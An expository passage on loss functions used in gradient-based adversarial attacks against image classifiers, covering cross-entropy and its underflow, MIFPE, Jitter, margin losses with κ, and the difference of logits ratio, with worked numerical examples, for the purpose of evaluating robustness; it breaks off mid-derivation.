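# Loss functions for steering neural network outputs in adversarial attacks

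## What an attack loss does

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a neural network's input, often too small for a person to notice, that makes the network give a wrong output. In the best-known cases, an attacker slightly alters the pixels of an image, so that the network labels a photograph "truck" when a person still sees a cat. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, traces the usual method of finding such changes to 2013, when two research groups independently wrote the attacker's aim as a numerical objective, called the attack loss, and followed its gradient. There are many ways to write an attack loss, and the choice determines which of the network's outputs change, in which direction, and often whether the attack succeeds.

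### The classifier and the attacker

A classifier takes an input x and computes a raw score for every class it can output. These scores are the logits, written z_i for class i, and the class with the largest logit is the prediction. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The probabilities are positive, add up to one and are in the same order as the logits. They depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to every logit does not change them.

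Take a photograph of a Persian cat and a network with five classes:

| Class | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Persian cat (true) | 4.0 | 0.549 |
| Siamese cat | 3.5 | 0.333 |
| Tabby cat | 2.0 | 0.074 |
| Truck | 1.0 | 0.027 |
| Speed sign | 0.5 | 0.017 |

The prediction is correct, but Siamese cat trails by only half a point.

A perturbation budget ε caps how much the attacker may change the photograph, and a norm defines how to measure the change. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the cap applies to each pixel value separately, so a budget of 8/255 lets every value rise or fall by at most 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. Under the ℓ2 norm, the cap applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change, so a few pixels can change a lot if the rest stay the same. *VanillaBench* (2026), which draws on the public RobustBench leaderboard of attack-resistant networks, lists ℓ∞ budgets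 of 8/255 for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. These norms are imperfect measures of what people can see, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) concede in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*.

Gradient attacks also need white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the network, because differentiating the logits with respect to the pixels requires the network's parameters. Few real attackers have this access, but NIST says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst adversary it could face. An attacker without access can build the change on a different network and hope that it transfers to the target.

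An untargeted attack succeeds if the network predicts any wrong class. On the cat photograph, the easiest way is to close the half-point gap to Siamese cat. In a targeted attack, the attacker names a class t in advance. If t is truck, the gap to close is 3.0, and truck's logit must exceed those of the other cat classes as well as the Persian's. Results for targeted attacks therefore depend on how the target is chosen. Carlini and Wagner report results for three choices: a random target, the easiest target for each image, and the hardest.

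### A question with no useful gradient

What the untargeted attacker really wants to know is whether the network now gets the image wrong. Guo, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *MOS-Attack*, write this as the maximisation of a 0-1 loss, which equals 1 if the network misclassifies the changed input and 0 if it does not. With y for the true class and δ for the change:

maximise 1[argmax_i z_i(x + δ) ≠ y] over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

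The 0-1 loss does not measure partial progress. Suppose a small change to the input lowers the Persian logit from 4.0 to 3.8 and raises the Siamese logit from 3.5 to 3.7. The Persian logit's lead has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.1, but the loss is still 0. It stays at 0 until the Siamese logit overtakes, then jumps to 1 and stays there. The gradient is therefore zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined, so the attacker can't use it to find which way to change the input.

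So the attacker instead maximises a surrogate loss, which is differentiable and rises, at least roughly, as the network comes closer to an error. Guo and colleagues work with eight such losses, including several found by automated searches. The oldest in common use is cross-entropy, −log p_y, which is also the usual training loss. On the cat photograph it is −log 0.549, or about 0.60.

A surrogate loss that is good for training may not be good for attacking. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) explains why. Training surrogates are upper bounds on the classification error, so minimising the surrogate also pushes the error down. An attacker maximises the surrogate instead, and raising an upper bound does not necessarily raise the error. To put numbers on the paper's example, suppose a network has ten classes and the attacker can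 reach two points. At the first, the true class has probability 0.11, one wrong class has 0.09 and the other eight have 0.10 each. At the second, the true class has 0.49 and a single wrong class has 0.51. Cross-entropy is about 2.21 at the first point and 0.71 at the second, so an attacker who maximises it will choose the first, where the network is still right, over the second, where it is wrong.

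That example is contrived, but a similar gap appears in measurements. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded the cross-entropy at every step of attacks on small networks that classify pictures of clothing, using 3,000 correctly classified images per network. Among the networks that had undergone adversarial training (training on attacked inputs), the average loss curves looked similar even when the share of images still classified correctly after the attack differed substantially, so the size of the increase in loss is a poor guide to how often an attack succeeds.

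### One step of projected gradient descent

Given a surrogate, the standard way to maximise it is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the reference attack. It repeats one update:

x_new = Π( x_old + α · sign(∇ₓL) )

Here L is the attack loss, α is the step size and Π is the projection back into the budget. The attacker usually starts at a random point inside the budget and then does the following.

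1. Run the image through the network, compute L from the logits, and obtain by backpropagation the gradient ∇ₓL, which has one entry per pixel value.
2. Keep only the sign of each entry.
3. Move every pixel value by α in the direction of its sign.
4. Return any value that has left the budget to the nearest allowed one, and do the same for values outside the range a pixel can take.

If a pixel's original value is 100 on the scale from 0 to 255 and the budget is 8, it may range from 92 to 108. If it is at 107 and the sign of its gradient is positive, a step of 2 takes it to 109, and the projection puts it back at 108.

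Taking the sign of the gradient suits the ℓ∞ budget because the budget limits each pixel separately. As long as the loss is close to linear nearby, moving every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction raises the loss increases it fastest. A single such step of size ε is the older fast gradient sign method, which Mądry and colleagues treat as the one-step case of PGD. Durgule's settings are typical of current practice. The attack takes 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget, from three random starts, and the network is counted as wrong on an image if any start succeeds.

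The word "descent" in PGD is misleading, since the attacker increases the loss. Mądry and colleagues describe PGD as descent on the negative of the loss. Other papers, such as *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of more than 100 attack implementations, define losses that are large when the network is right and have the attacker minimise them. The two conventions differ by a minus sign. In every formula below, the attacker maximises the loss.

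### Where the loss comes in

Most of that procedure has nothing to do with the loss. The loss is a function of the logits and the logits are functions of the pixels, so the chain rule splits the gradient in two:

∇ₓL = Σ_i (∂L/∂z_i) · ∇ₓz_i

The factor ∇ₓz_i is how much logit i would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter. It depends on the network, so the choice of loss doesn't affect it. The loss contributes to the step only through ∂L/∂z_i, which is a single number for each class. An attack loss is therefore a rule for setting one weight per class at each step, based on the current logits.

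*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the weights for cross-entropy as p_y − 1 for the true class and p_i for every other class. The table lists them for the cat photograph, alongside the weights of two other losses. The first is the Siamese logit minus the Persian logit. The second is log p_t with truck as the target. This is cross-entropy with the sign reversed and the target in place of the true class, the form that *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives for targeted attacks.

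| Class | Cross-entropy | Siamese minus Persian | Cross-entropy aimed at truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | −0.451 | −1 | −0.549 |
| Siamese cat | 0.333 | 1 | −0.333 |
| Tabby cat | 0.074 | 0 | −0.074 |
| Truck | 0.027 | 0 | 0.973 |
| Speed sign | 0.017 | 0 | −0.017 |

These differences can change the direction in which PGD moves a pixel, even with the same network, image and budget. For example, a small increase in one pixel's brightness might raise the Persian logit at a rate of 1.0 and the Siamese logit at 1.2, lower the tabby logit at 2.0, and leave the other two unchanged. Under cross-entropy, the pixel's gradient entry is −0.451 × 1.0 + 0.333 × 1.2 − 0.074 × 2.0, or about −0.20, so PGD darkens the pixel. Under the plain difference, the entry is 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.2, so PGD brightens it. The tabby logit has a small weight in cross-entropy and none in the plain difference, which is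 enough to reverse the step.

PGD keeps only the signs of the gradient, so multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the step. Only their proportions matter, unless the weights become so small that the computer rounds them to zero. This rounding is the best-known weakness of cross-entropy.

Some attacks also use the value of the loss. Auto-PGD, a variant by Croce and Hein, starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget. When the loss stops improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point found so far. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) describes a general PGD procedure in which the surrogate loss determines the direction of each step. After each step, the attacker checks the 0-1 loss, which shows whether the attack has succeeded, and can stop at the first success.

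### Measuring robustness

Researchers mostly run these attacks to measure how well a network resists them. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly under attack, so a stronger attack gives a lower figure. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker achieves the stated goal.

For untargeted attacks, the success rate and robust accuracy can add up to 100%. Cinà and colleagues compute the success rate over the whole test set and define robust accuracy as one minus that rate. The success rate changes if it covers only the images that the network classified correctly before the attack. Suppose a network gets 900 of 1,000 images right before the attack and 400 after it. Robust accuracy is 40%, and the success rate is 60% over the whole test set but 56% over the 900 images. For targeted attacks, the two measures need not add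 up to 100%, because an attack can fail even when the network is wrong. For example, an attack meant to make the network output "truck" has failed if the network outputs "Siamese cat".

A network's true robust accuracy is its accuracy against the best possible change to each image, and no attacker can be sure of having found that change. Gowal and colleagues point out that any weaker attack gives only an upper bound on the true figure, so a poor attack loss makes a network look safer than it is.

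Defences have often seemed robust only because existing attacks failed to find the adversarial examples that remained. Defensive distillation, a retraining method, cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's new attacks reached 100% against it. Two years later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) identified seven defences at ICLR 2018 that relied on gradient masking, which deprives the attacker of useful gradients without removing the adversarial examples.

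Croce and Hein's response was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning and that Yu and colleagues call the de facto standard. It consists of:

- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, untargeted;
- Auto-PGD on a targeted version of the difference of logits ratio (DLR), a loss that divides the gap between two logits by a measure of the logits' spread, run against nine target classes;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, also against nine targets;
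- Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's scores and no gradients, with 5,000 queries.

The first three attacks in AutoAttack run for 100 iterations each, and the network fails on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 networks from published defences, and for 13 of them it was more than ten percentage points lower.

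The first two attacks on the list use the same optimiser but differ in their loss and in whether they are targeted, so comparing their results gives some idea of how much the objective can matter. A CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues has similar robust accuracy under both, with 44.75% under the first and 44.28% under the second. Pang and colleagues had reported 31.4% robust accuracy for their CIFAR-10 network, but it has 89.48% under the first attack and 0% under the second.

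This problem also appears in recent work. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) describes preliminary runs of Auto-PGD on cross-entropy at a budget of 255/255, which lets every pixel take any value. The attacker can therefore replace the image with any other, so the true robust accuracy of any network that ever changes its prediction is zero. On one network, the attack did not reduce accuracy to zero even after extensive tuning, and the researchers switched to DLR.

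## Cross-entropy and why its gradient can fail

Cross-entropy (CE) is the obvious loss to attack with, since most classifiers have already trained on it. Its gradient is also easy to derive. Putting the softmax formula into −log p_y gives

CE = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

The derivative of the second term with respect to z_i is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of all the exponentials, which is p_i. The first term contributes −1 for the true class and nothing for the others. So

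∂CE/∂z_i = p_i − 1[i = y]

This is the list of probabilities minus the one-hot label, which has 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. For the cat photograph, the subtraction gives the cross-entropy weights in the previous section's table.

These weights add up to zero, so the gradient with respect to the pixels has a second form:

∇ₓCE = Σ_{i≠y} p_i · ∇ₓ(z_i − z_y)

A step along this gradient acts on the gap between every wrong class and the true class, with each gap weighted by the wrong class's probability. On the photograph, 74% of the weight goes to the gap with Siamese cat, 16% to tabby cat, and 10% to truck and speed sign together. Classes with no chance of winning can therefore together outweigh the one that is about to win. The total weight, 1 − p_y, also shrinks towards zero as the network becomes more confident in the true class.

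### High loss without an error

If the network misclassifies an input, some wrong class is at least as probable as the true one, so p_y is at most 1/2 and CE is at least ln 2, about 0.69. If the network is right, the true class is the most probable of K classes, so p_y is at least 1/K and CE is at most ln K. A loss below ln 2 therefore guarantees a correct prediction and a loss above ln K guarantees an error, while a loss between them can occur with either.

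With two classes, there is no range of losses in which a prediction can be either right or wrong. With ten classes this range runs from 0.69 to 2.30, with 100 classes to 4.61, and with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet to 6.91. The contrived ten-class example from the previous section, with losses of 2.21 and 0.71, spans almost the whole range. Robey and colleagues add that the maximised surrogate can be arbitrarily large without any error. For CE this requires an arbitrarily large number of classes, because the loss of a correctly classified input is at most ln K.

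The same thing happens on real images. *Sequential Difference Maximization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the outputs for two altered versions of one CIFAR-10 image, both within a budget of 8/255. The true class is number 4 and the main rival is number 6 (cat and dog, if the numbering follows the data set's usual order).

| | Failed attack | Successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Class 4 (true) | 30.25% | 34.74% |
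| Class 6 | 20.24% | 57.45% |
| Other eight classes together | 49.50% | 7.81% |
| Cross-entropy | 1.196 | 1.057 |

The failed attack has the higher loss because it took more probability away from the true class, but it spread that probability over eight classes, each with less than 10%. At that point, 71% of the weight in the CE gradient is still on those eight classes. An attack that kept only its highest-loss input would keep the failed input and discard the successful one. One pair can't show how often this happens, but Liu and colleagues considered it reason enough to build an attack that changes its loss in stages.

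*Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) provides better evidence of how much CE can lower an attack's success rate. It tested losses inside Square Attack, which uses no gradients and so can't be affected by vanishing ones. With a budget of 15,000 queries against a ResNet-50 image classifier, the attack succeeded on 85.0% of images with CE and on 98.7% with the margin, the largest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit. Picking one wrong class early in the run and targeting only that class raised the CE figure to 98.0%, which closed nearly all of the gap.

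Durgule's loss curves looked alike for the two adversarially trained networks, even though their robust accuracy differed by nearly 60 percentage points. This is weaker evidence than it first seems, because Durgule recorded the loss curves at a budget of 0.1 but measured robust accuracy at 0.2. The difference in budgets may explain some of the mismatch.

### Multiplying the logits

CE has another weakness, which has nothing to do with how many classes there are. Multiply every logit by the same positive number and the network makes exactly the same predictions, with exactly the same adversarial examples. The probabilities change, though, and so do the weights in the gradient. Here are the weights for the cat photograph after multiplying its logits by various factors, as a computer would get them in 32-bit arithmetic:

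| Factor | Gap between top two | Persian (true) | Siamese | Tabby | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | −0.796 | 0.203 | 0.200 | 0.198 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.451 | 0.333 | 0.074 | 0.027 |
| 10 | 5 | −0.007 | 0.007 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 40 | 20 | 0 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻³⁵ | 0 |
| 250 | 125 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a factor of 250, the Siamese probability should be about e^−125, or 5 × 10⁻⁵⁵. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero, which is called floating-point underflow. All the weights are then zero, so the gradient and its sign are also zero, and PGD leaves the image where it started. The measured robust accuracy is then close to the accuracy on unaltered images, however fragile the network is.

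In *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, Yu and Xu put the threshold at a gap of 16.64 in 16-bit arithmetic, 103.28 in 32-bit and 744.44 in 64-bit. At these gaps, e^−gap reaches the smallest positive number each format can represent.

The row for a factor of 40 shows that the computed gradient can be wrong well before the threshold. The true class's weight is p_y − 1, and p_y is about 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹. But 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so p_y rounds to 1 and the weight to zero. PGD still has a direction, but it no longer depends on the Persian logit. If brightening a pixel would raise the Persian logit at a rate of 1.2 and the Siamese logit at 1.0, PGD brightens it, even though this widens the gap the attacker wants to close.

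Gaps this large occur in published defences. Yu and Xu found gaps of roughly 5,000 to 25,000, far too large even for 64-bit arithmetic, in a CIFAR-10 network trained with a method called neural level sets. PGD on CE lowers this network's accuracy only from 81.30% on unaltered images to 79.12%, while the best known attacks lower it to 39.77%. Croce and Hein had earlier attacked the same network after dividing its logits by 10, 100 and 1,000. Without the division, almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing made PGD effective again, which is strong evidence that scale was the cause, since nothing else had changed.

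Text classifiers have this problem too. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan et al., 2024) found that severe miscalibration, where a classifier's stated confidence doesn't match its accuracy, interferes with the search for adversarial examples and makes the classifier look more robust. This can happen by accident. The paper recommends that every robustness test include temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant before the softmax.

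A defender can also exploit scale. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) multiplies the logits by a random positive factor, so an attacker who sees only the network's scores can't tell whether the gap between two logits shrank because of the latest change to the image or because of the factor. But the scaling doesn't change the ratio of any two gaps, so in principle an attacker can cancel the factor by using a loss that is a ratio of gaps, such as DLR.

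### Logits that are too small

The top row of the table shows the opposite extreme. With the logits divided by 100, no number is close to underflow, but the four wrong classes have almost equal weights. Truck gets nearly as much weight in the gradient as Siamese cat, although the gap to truck is six times as wide.

In *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021) compared 19 attack-resistant CIFAR-10 networks and found that two, one by Jin and Rinard and one by Pang and colleagues, had logits close to zero and never gave any class a probability above 0.51. CE on such a network is at least 0.67 for every image, attacked or not, so almost every correct prediction has a loss that a wrong prediction could also have.

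The nearly equal weights are a more likely cause of CE's failure on these networks than the small change in loss from one step to the next, which is how Schwinn and colleagues explain it. PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, and Auto-PGD only checks whether the loss went up, so small changes alone should do little harm unless they are small enough to vanish in rounding.

### Dividing by the gap

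If the logits are on the wrong scale, the attacker can put them on a better one. Yu and Xu's loss, MIFPE (short for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors"), does so at every step:

L = CE(T · z / Δ, y), with Δ the largest logit minus the second-largest and T about 1

When T is 1, the gap between the top two scaled logits is always 1. The cat photograph's logits become 8, 7, 4, 2 and 1, and the weights are −0.280, 0.265, 0.013, 0.002 and 0.001. Siamese cat has 94% of the positive weight, up from 74%. Multiplying the original logits by 250 doesn't change the weights, because Δ grows by the same factor.

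That can be enough to reverse a step. In the previous section, PGD darkened a pixel under CE and brightened it under the plain difference of two logits. The MIFPE entry for that pixel is −0.280 × 1.0 + 0.265 × 1.2 − 0.013 × 2.0, or about 0.01, so PGD brightens it.

The attacker has to treat Δ as a constant when differentiating, which programmers call detaching. Otherwise, with two classes for example, the gradient would be zero everywhere, because the scaled gap is always T and the loss is therefore always log(1 + e^−T).

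Detaching means that the MIFPE gradient can point the right way while the loss value moves the wrong way. Suppose the Persian and Siamese logits move from 4.0 and 3.5 to 3.8 and 3.7. The network is now much closer to an error, and CE rises from 0.60 to 0.77, but the MIFPE value falls from 0.33 to 0.31 because dividing by a smaller Δ pushes the other three classes further away. Auto-PGD relies on the loss value to judge progress, so it should track something else, such as the unscaled margin.

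### Is rounding really the cause?

Yu and Xu argue that ordinary rounding error, well below the underflow threshold, is a main reason, though not the only one, why CE overestimates robustness in general, not just on the few unusual networks where it underflows. To test this, they ran PGD with the scaled gap T held fixed throughout each attack, and varied T between attacks from about 0.1 to over 100. The attack was strongest near T = 1 and weakened on either side. Their calculated relative error for a two-class gradient is also lowest near T = 1 and rises on either side.

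Another experiment in the same paper counts against this reading. Yu and Xu repeated the attacks in 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, and apart from the point where underflow sets in, the results hardly changed. Going from 32 to 64 bits makes rounding errors about 500 million times smaller, so if those errors were weakening the attack, it should have become noticeably stronger. They conclude only that extra precision is not a practical remedy.

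The changing class weights explain the results better. A small T spreads the weight over many classes and a large T concentrates it on the runner-up, in any number format. This explanation also fits the results on images where CE failed and MIFPE succeeded. Under CE, the true class's lead dropped almost to zero in the first few steps and then stayed just above it for the rest of the attack, whereas under MIFPE it kept falling and became negative. As the lead shrinks, MIFPE multiplies the logits by a larger factor, so nearly all the weight goes to the runner-up, while under CE the other classes keep their share.

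Yu and Xu also report that an attack gets stronger as more logits contribute to the gradient, and they cite this as an argument against losses that include only two or three. But they controlled the number of logits by choosing a scale at which the rest underflowed. Including more logits therefore also meant using a smaller scale, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two changes made the attack stronger.

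### The best factor

MIFPE's T of about 1 came from experiments. In their later paper, Yu and colleagues derive a value instead and call the result T-MIFPE. They assume that the rounding error in the gradient has a fixed worst-case size, whatever the scale. The relative error is then smallest where the quantity being rounded is largest. While the network is still right, that quantity is proportional to

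g(t) = (t / Δ) · (1 − p_y)

where t takes the place of T and p_y is the true class's probability after scaling.

With two classes, 1 − p_y is 1/(1 + e^t), so the task is to maximise t/(1 + e^t). Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 + e^t = t·e^t, or

t = 1 + e^−t

which has the solution t ≈ 1.28. At that point t/(1 + e^t) is 0.278, compared with 0.269 at MIFPE's fixed value of 1. The fixed value therefore gives up about 3% of the maximum, and the bound on the relative error is higher by about the same proportion. In 32-bit arithmetic the error is around one part in ten million to begin with, so a 3% improvement should hardly matter, and T-MIFPE's measured advantage over MIFPE is indeed mostly under 0.1 of a percentage point.

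The assumption of a fixed error also fits only the weight p_y − 1, which comes from subtracting two nearly equal numbers. The weights of the wrong classes are small numbers that the computer stores directly, so their rounding error shrinks with them.

For any number of classes, the paper gives the best factor as

t* = Δ · B(B − 1) / (−S)

B = Σ_j exp(t(z_j − z_max)/Δ)

S = Σ_j (z_j − z_max) · exp(t(z_j − z_max)/Δ)

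where z_max is the largest logit. This looks like something one can simply evaluate, but B and S both contain t. It is a fixed-point equation, with the unknown on both sides. The paper obtains t* as the root of a function that it describes as linear in t, which would be true only if B and S were constants.

Yu and colleagues recompute t* before every step, because the logits change, but they give neither a solver nor code. The simplest method is to start from t = 1 and repeatedly substitute the current value into the right-hand side. On the cat photograph this gives 1.17, then 1.19, and settles at 1.20. If m wrong classes tie for second place, however, the equation becomes t = 1 + m·e^−t, and for m ≥ 8 the values oscillate around the solution without converging. Searching directly for the t that maximises g(t) avoids this. Stopping after one round would also do little harm. In the two-class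 case one round gives t = 1.37, where t/(1 + e^t) is still 0.278 to three decimals.

Once an untargeted attack has succeeded, a different rule applies:

t* = max{1, λ · (z_max − z_second) / (z_max − z_y)}

Here λ is the underflow threshold and z_second is the second-largest logit. The rule scales the logits up as far as possible without the true class's probability underflowing. If the true class has the second-largest logit, t* jumps from around 1 to 103.28 in 32-bit arithmetic. This doesn't affect robust accuracy, since the image already counts as misclassified.

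It matters more for targeted attacks, where Yu and colleagues use the same rule until the attack succeeds, with the target in place of the true class. For the cat photograph with truck as the target, t* is 103.28 × 0.5 / 3.0, or about 17. At that scale the Persian probability is practically 1, and the loss is approximately the truck logit minus the Persian logit. The paper's experiments cover only untargeted attacks, so they don't show whether the rule helps with targeted ones.

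### Jitter

Schwinn and colleagues' loss, Jitter, is older than MIFPE and changes more than the scale. It has three parts:

1. Divide the logits by the largest absolute value among them, multiply by 10 and apply the softmax.
2. Add Gaussian noise to the resulting probabilities.
3. Take the Euclidean distance between the result and the one-hot label.

After a success, Jitter also divides the distance by the size of the change to the image, which favours smaller changes.

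The multiplier in the first part hardly needs tuning. Values between 2 and 20 worked about equally well in a preliminary test, which is another reason to doubt that the difference between 1 and 1.28 in MIFPE matters. However, the normalisation can fail when the same large constant is added to every logit. Adding 100, for example, changes no prediction and no softmax probability, but it raises the largest absolute logit on the cat photograph from 4 to 104. The scaled gap between the top two logits then drops from 1.25 to 0.05, which brings back the problem of nearly equal weights. MIFPE avoids this because it divides by a difference, which the added constant does not change.

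The Euclidean distance in the third part goes some way towards correcting CE's preference for scattered probability. Leaving out the noise, its square is

(1 − p_y)² + Σ_{i≠y} p_i²

For a given p_y, this distance is largest when all the remaining probability is on one wrong class. For the unscaled probabilities of the CIFAR-10 pair, it is 0.75 for the failed attack and 0.87 for the successful one, which is the right order. But the order is still wrong for the contrived ten-class example, where the distance is 0.94 for the correct prediction and 0.72 for the error.

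The noise randomly shifts the class weights at each step, so the attack tries wrong classes it would otherwise neglect. Schwinn and colleagues tune the amount of noise for each network on 100 images. They found that noise doesn't help cross-entropy, whose value depends only on the true class's probability.

They also added the parts one at a time to Auto-PGD on the Jin and Rinard network. Accuracy under attack was 52.34% with plain CE, 18.29% with rescaled logits, 18.13% after adding the Euclidean distance, and 7.54% after also adding noise. Rescaling alone lowered accuracy by 34 points, even though this network's logits are so close to zero that underflow can't have been the problem.

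## Margins between two classes

MIFPE and Jitter keep the softmax and rescale the logits that go into it. The attacker can also leave the softmax out and maximise the gap between two logits:

M = max_{i≠y} z_i − z_y

This is the margin loss, which many papers call the CW loss after Carlini and Wagner. On the cat photograph, Siamese cat has the largest wrong-class logit, so M = 3.5 − 4.0 = −0.5.

M is positive exactly when some wrong class has a larger logit than the true class, which means the network's prediction is wrong. In a tie, M is 0 and the prediction could be counted either way. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, count ties as errors, so M is negative for every correct prediction and non-negative for every error.

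Cross-entropy has no such threshold when there are more than two classes, and in two cases from the previous section it was higher for a correct prediction than for an error. The margin M, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two classes' probabilities, has the right sign for every prediction in both cases. In the contrived ten-class example, it is −0.10 for the correct prediction and 0.04 for the error. For the two altered CIFAR-10 images, it is −0.40 after the failed attack and 0.50 after the successful one.

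Croce and Hein point out that if the budget contains an adversarial example, the highest margin within the budget is positive, so an attacker who finds the maximum has found an error. The maximum of cross-entropy, however, may be at a correct prediction. PGD may not find the maximum of either loss.

A positive margin means that the attack succeeded on that image, but the average margin over many images doesn't show how often attacks succeed. Suppose network A classifies all 100 test images correctly under attack, each with a margin of −0.01. Network B gets 90 of them wrong by 0.01 each and has a margin of −10 on the other ten. The average margin is −0.01 for A and −0.99 for B, which makes B look much safer, although its robust accuracy is 10% and A's is 100%. Le and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible with cross-entropy, DLR and the margin at any positive budget, even when one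 network has perfect robust accuracy and the other almost none. Evaluators should therefore count the positive margins instead of averaging all the margins.

### Two logits and no others

The margin's weights are −1 for the true class, 1 for the strongest wrong class and 0 for the rest. They don't depend on how confident the network is, so they can't underflow. Carlini and Wagner saw the benefit on networks trained with defensive distillation, which had made the logits about 80 times larger. An older attack, which used the L-BFGS optimiser with cross-entropy aimed at a target class, failed on these networks because the gradient had rounded to zero. The same optimiser worked once they replaced cross-entropy with a logit margin.

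The margin also did better on ordinary networks. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the attacker looked for the smallest change that made the network output a chosen digit. Attacks using either cross-entropy or the margin succeeded every time, but for random targets the average change had an ℓ2 length of 4.35 with cross-entropy and 3.47 with the margin.

Their explanation is that logits change more evenly than probabilities. Along a straight line from an original image to its adversarial version, the target class's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. Its probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) recommends objectives based on logits for the same reason.

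The drawback is that the other logits don't contribute to the gradient. If a pixel affects only the tabby logit, its gradient entry is zero and PGD doesn't change it, even though tabby cat might be easier to reach than Siamese cat a few steps later. Yu and colleagues suspect that this weakens both the margin and DLR, but Yu and Xu's experiment on the number of logits doesn't show whether it does.

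### Targets and the parameter κ

Carlini and Wagner devised the margin for targeted attacks. With t as the target, it becomes

M_t = z_t − max_{i≠t} z_i

which is positive exactly when the network outputs t. With truck as the target, it is 1.0 − 4.0 = −3.0.

Some attacks use the simpler difference z_t − z_y. It is also −3.0 here, but a positive value guarantees only that the target's logit is higher than z_y, and a third class may have a higher logit than both. Suppose the truck logit rises to 3.6, the Persian logit falls to 3.5, and the Siamese cat logit rises to 3.9. Then z_t − z_y is 0.1, but the network outputs "Siamese cat", so the targeted attack has failed. M_t is −0.3 at this point, and its gradient is now that of the truck logit minus the Siamese cat logit.

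An attacker may want more than a bare win. Carlini and Wagner therefore cap the margin at a chosen lead κ (kappa):

L = min(z_t − max_{i≠t} z_i, κ)

With κ = 5, the loss rises until truck leads every other class by at least 5. Beyond that, the loss is constant, so its gradient is zero and PGD stops changing the image.

In Carlini and Wagner's own attack, κ also sets roughly how large a lead the final change produces. They set no fixed budget and minimise the size of the change minus c times L, where the constant c sets how much the loss counts. Once the lead passes κ, only the size of the change still has a gradient, so the optimiser shrinks the change until the lead is back at about κ.

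Published formulas for κ look different but mostly agree. Carlini and Wagner minimise max(max_{i≠t} z_i − z_t, −κ), which is −L. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the manual of a widely used software library, adds κ to this so that the loss reaches zero once the target class leads by κ. The constant doesn't affect the gradient. The library also has an untargeted version, which reaches zero once any wrong class leads the true class by κ.

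With κ = 0, the attack stops just past the decision boundary. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that any slight further change to the image may then undo it. A larger κ produces examples that withstand larger changes and are more likely to fool another network. Carlini and Wagner trained two networks, each on half of MNIST, and attacked one with κ between 0 and 40. The share of examples that also fooled the other network rose steadily with κ and was close to 100% at κ = 20. Reaching a similar share against a distilled network took κ = 40.

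κ is measured in logit units, so how hard a given value is to reach depends on the scale of the network's logits. A lead of 20 is large on an ordinary network but small on one whose logits are 80 times as large.

### The difference of logits ratio

The margin depends on scale too. If every logit doubles, so does the margin, although the network's decisions are the same. This doesn't change the steps of PGD, which uses only signs, but Croce and Hein note that extreme scaling could in principle still mask the gradient. Their alternative is the difference of logits ratio:

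DLR = (max_{i≠y} z_i − z_y) / (z_π1 − z_π3)

Here z_π1 is the largest logit and z_π3 is the third-largest. For the photograph, DLR is (3.5 − 4.0) / (4.0 − 2.0) = −0.25.

Shifting the logits or rescaling them by a positive factor does not change DLR. Replacing every z_i with a·z_i + b, where a > 0, keeps the logits in the same order, so the same classes appear in the formula. The numerator and denominator are both differences between two logits, so b cancels within each, and the common factor a cancels in the ratio. If the *Random Logit Scaling* defence draws a factor of 0.5 for one query and 2 for the next, the margin on an unchanged photograph goes from −0.25 to −1.0, but DLR is −0.25 both times.

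When the network classifies an input correctly, the true class has the largest logit and DLR lies between −1 and 0. The denominator uses the third-largest logit because, with the second-largest, z_π2, the ratio would be −1 for every correct prediction and its gradient would be zero.

The third logit also changes the direction of the attack. Let a be the true class's lead over the second class and b its lead over the third, so that DLR = −a/b. The weights are

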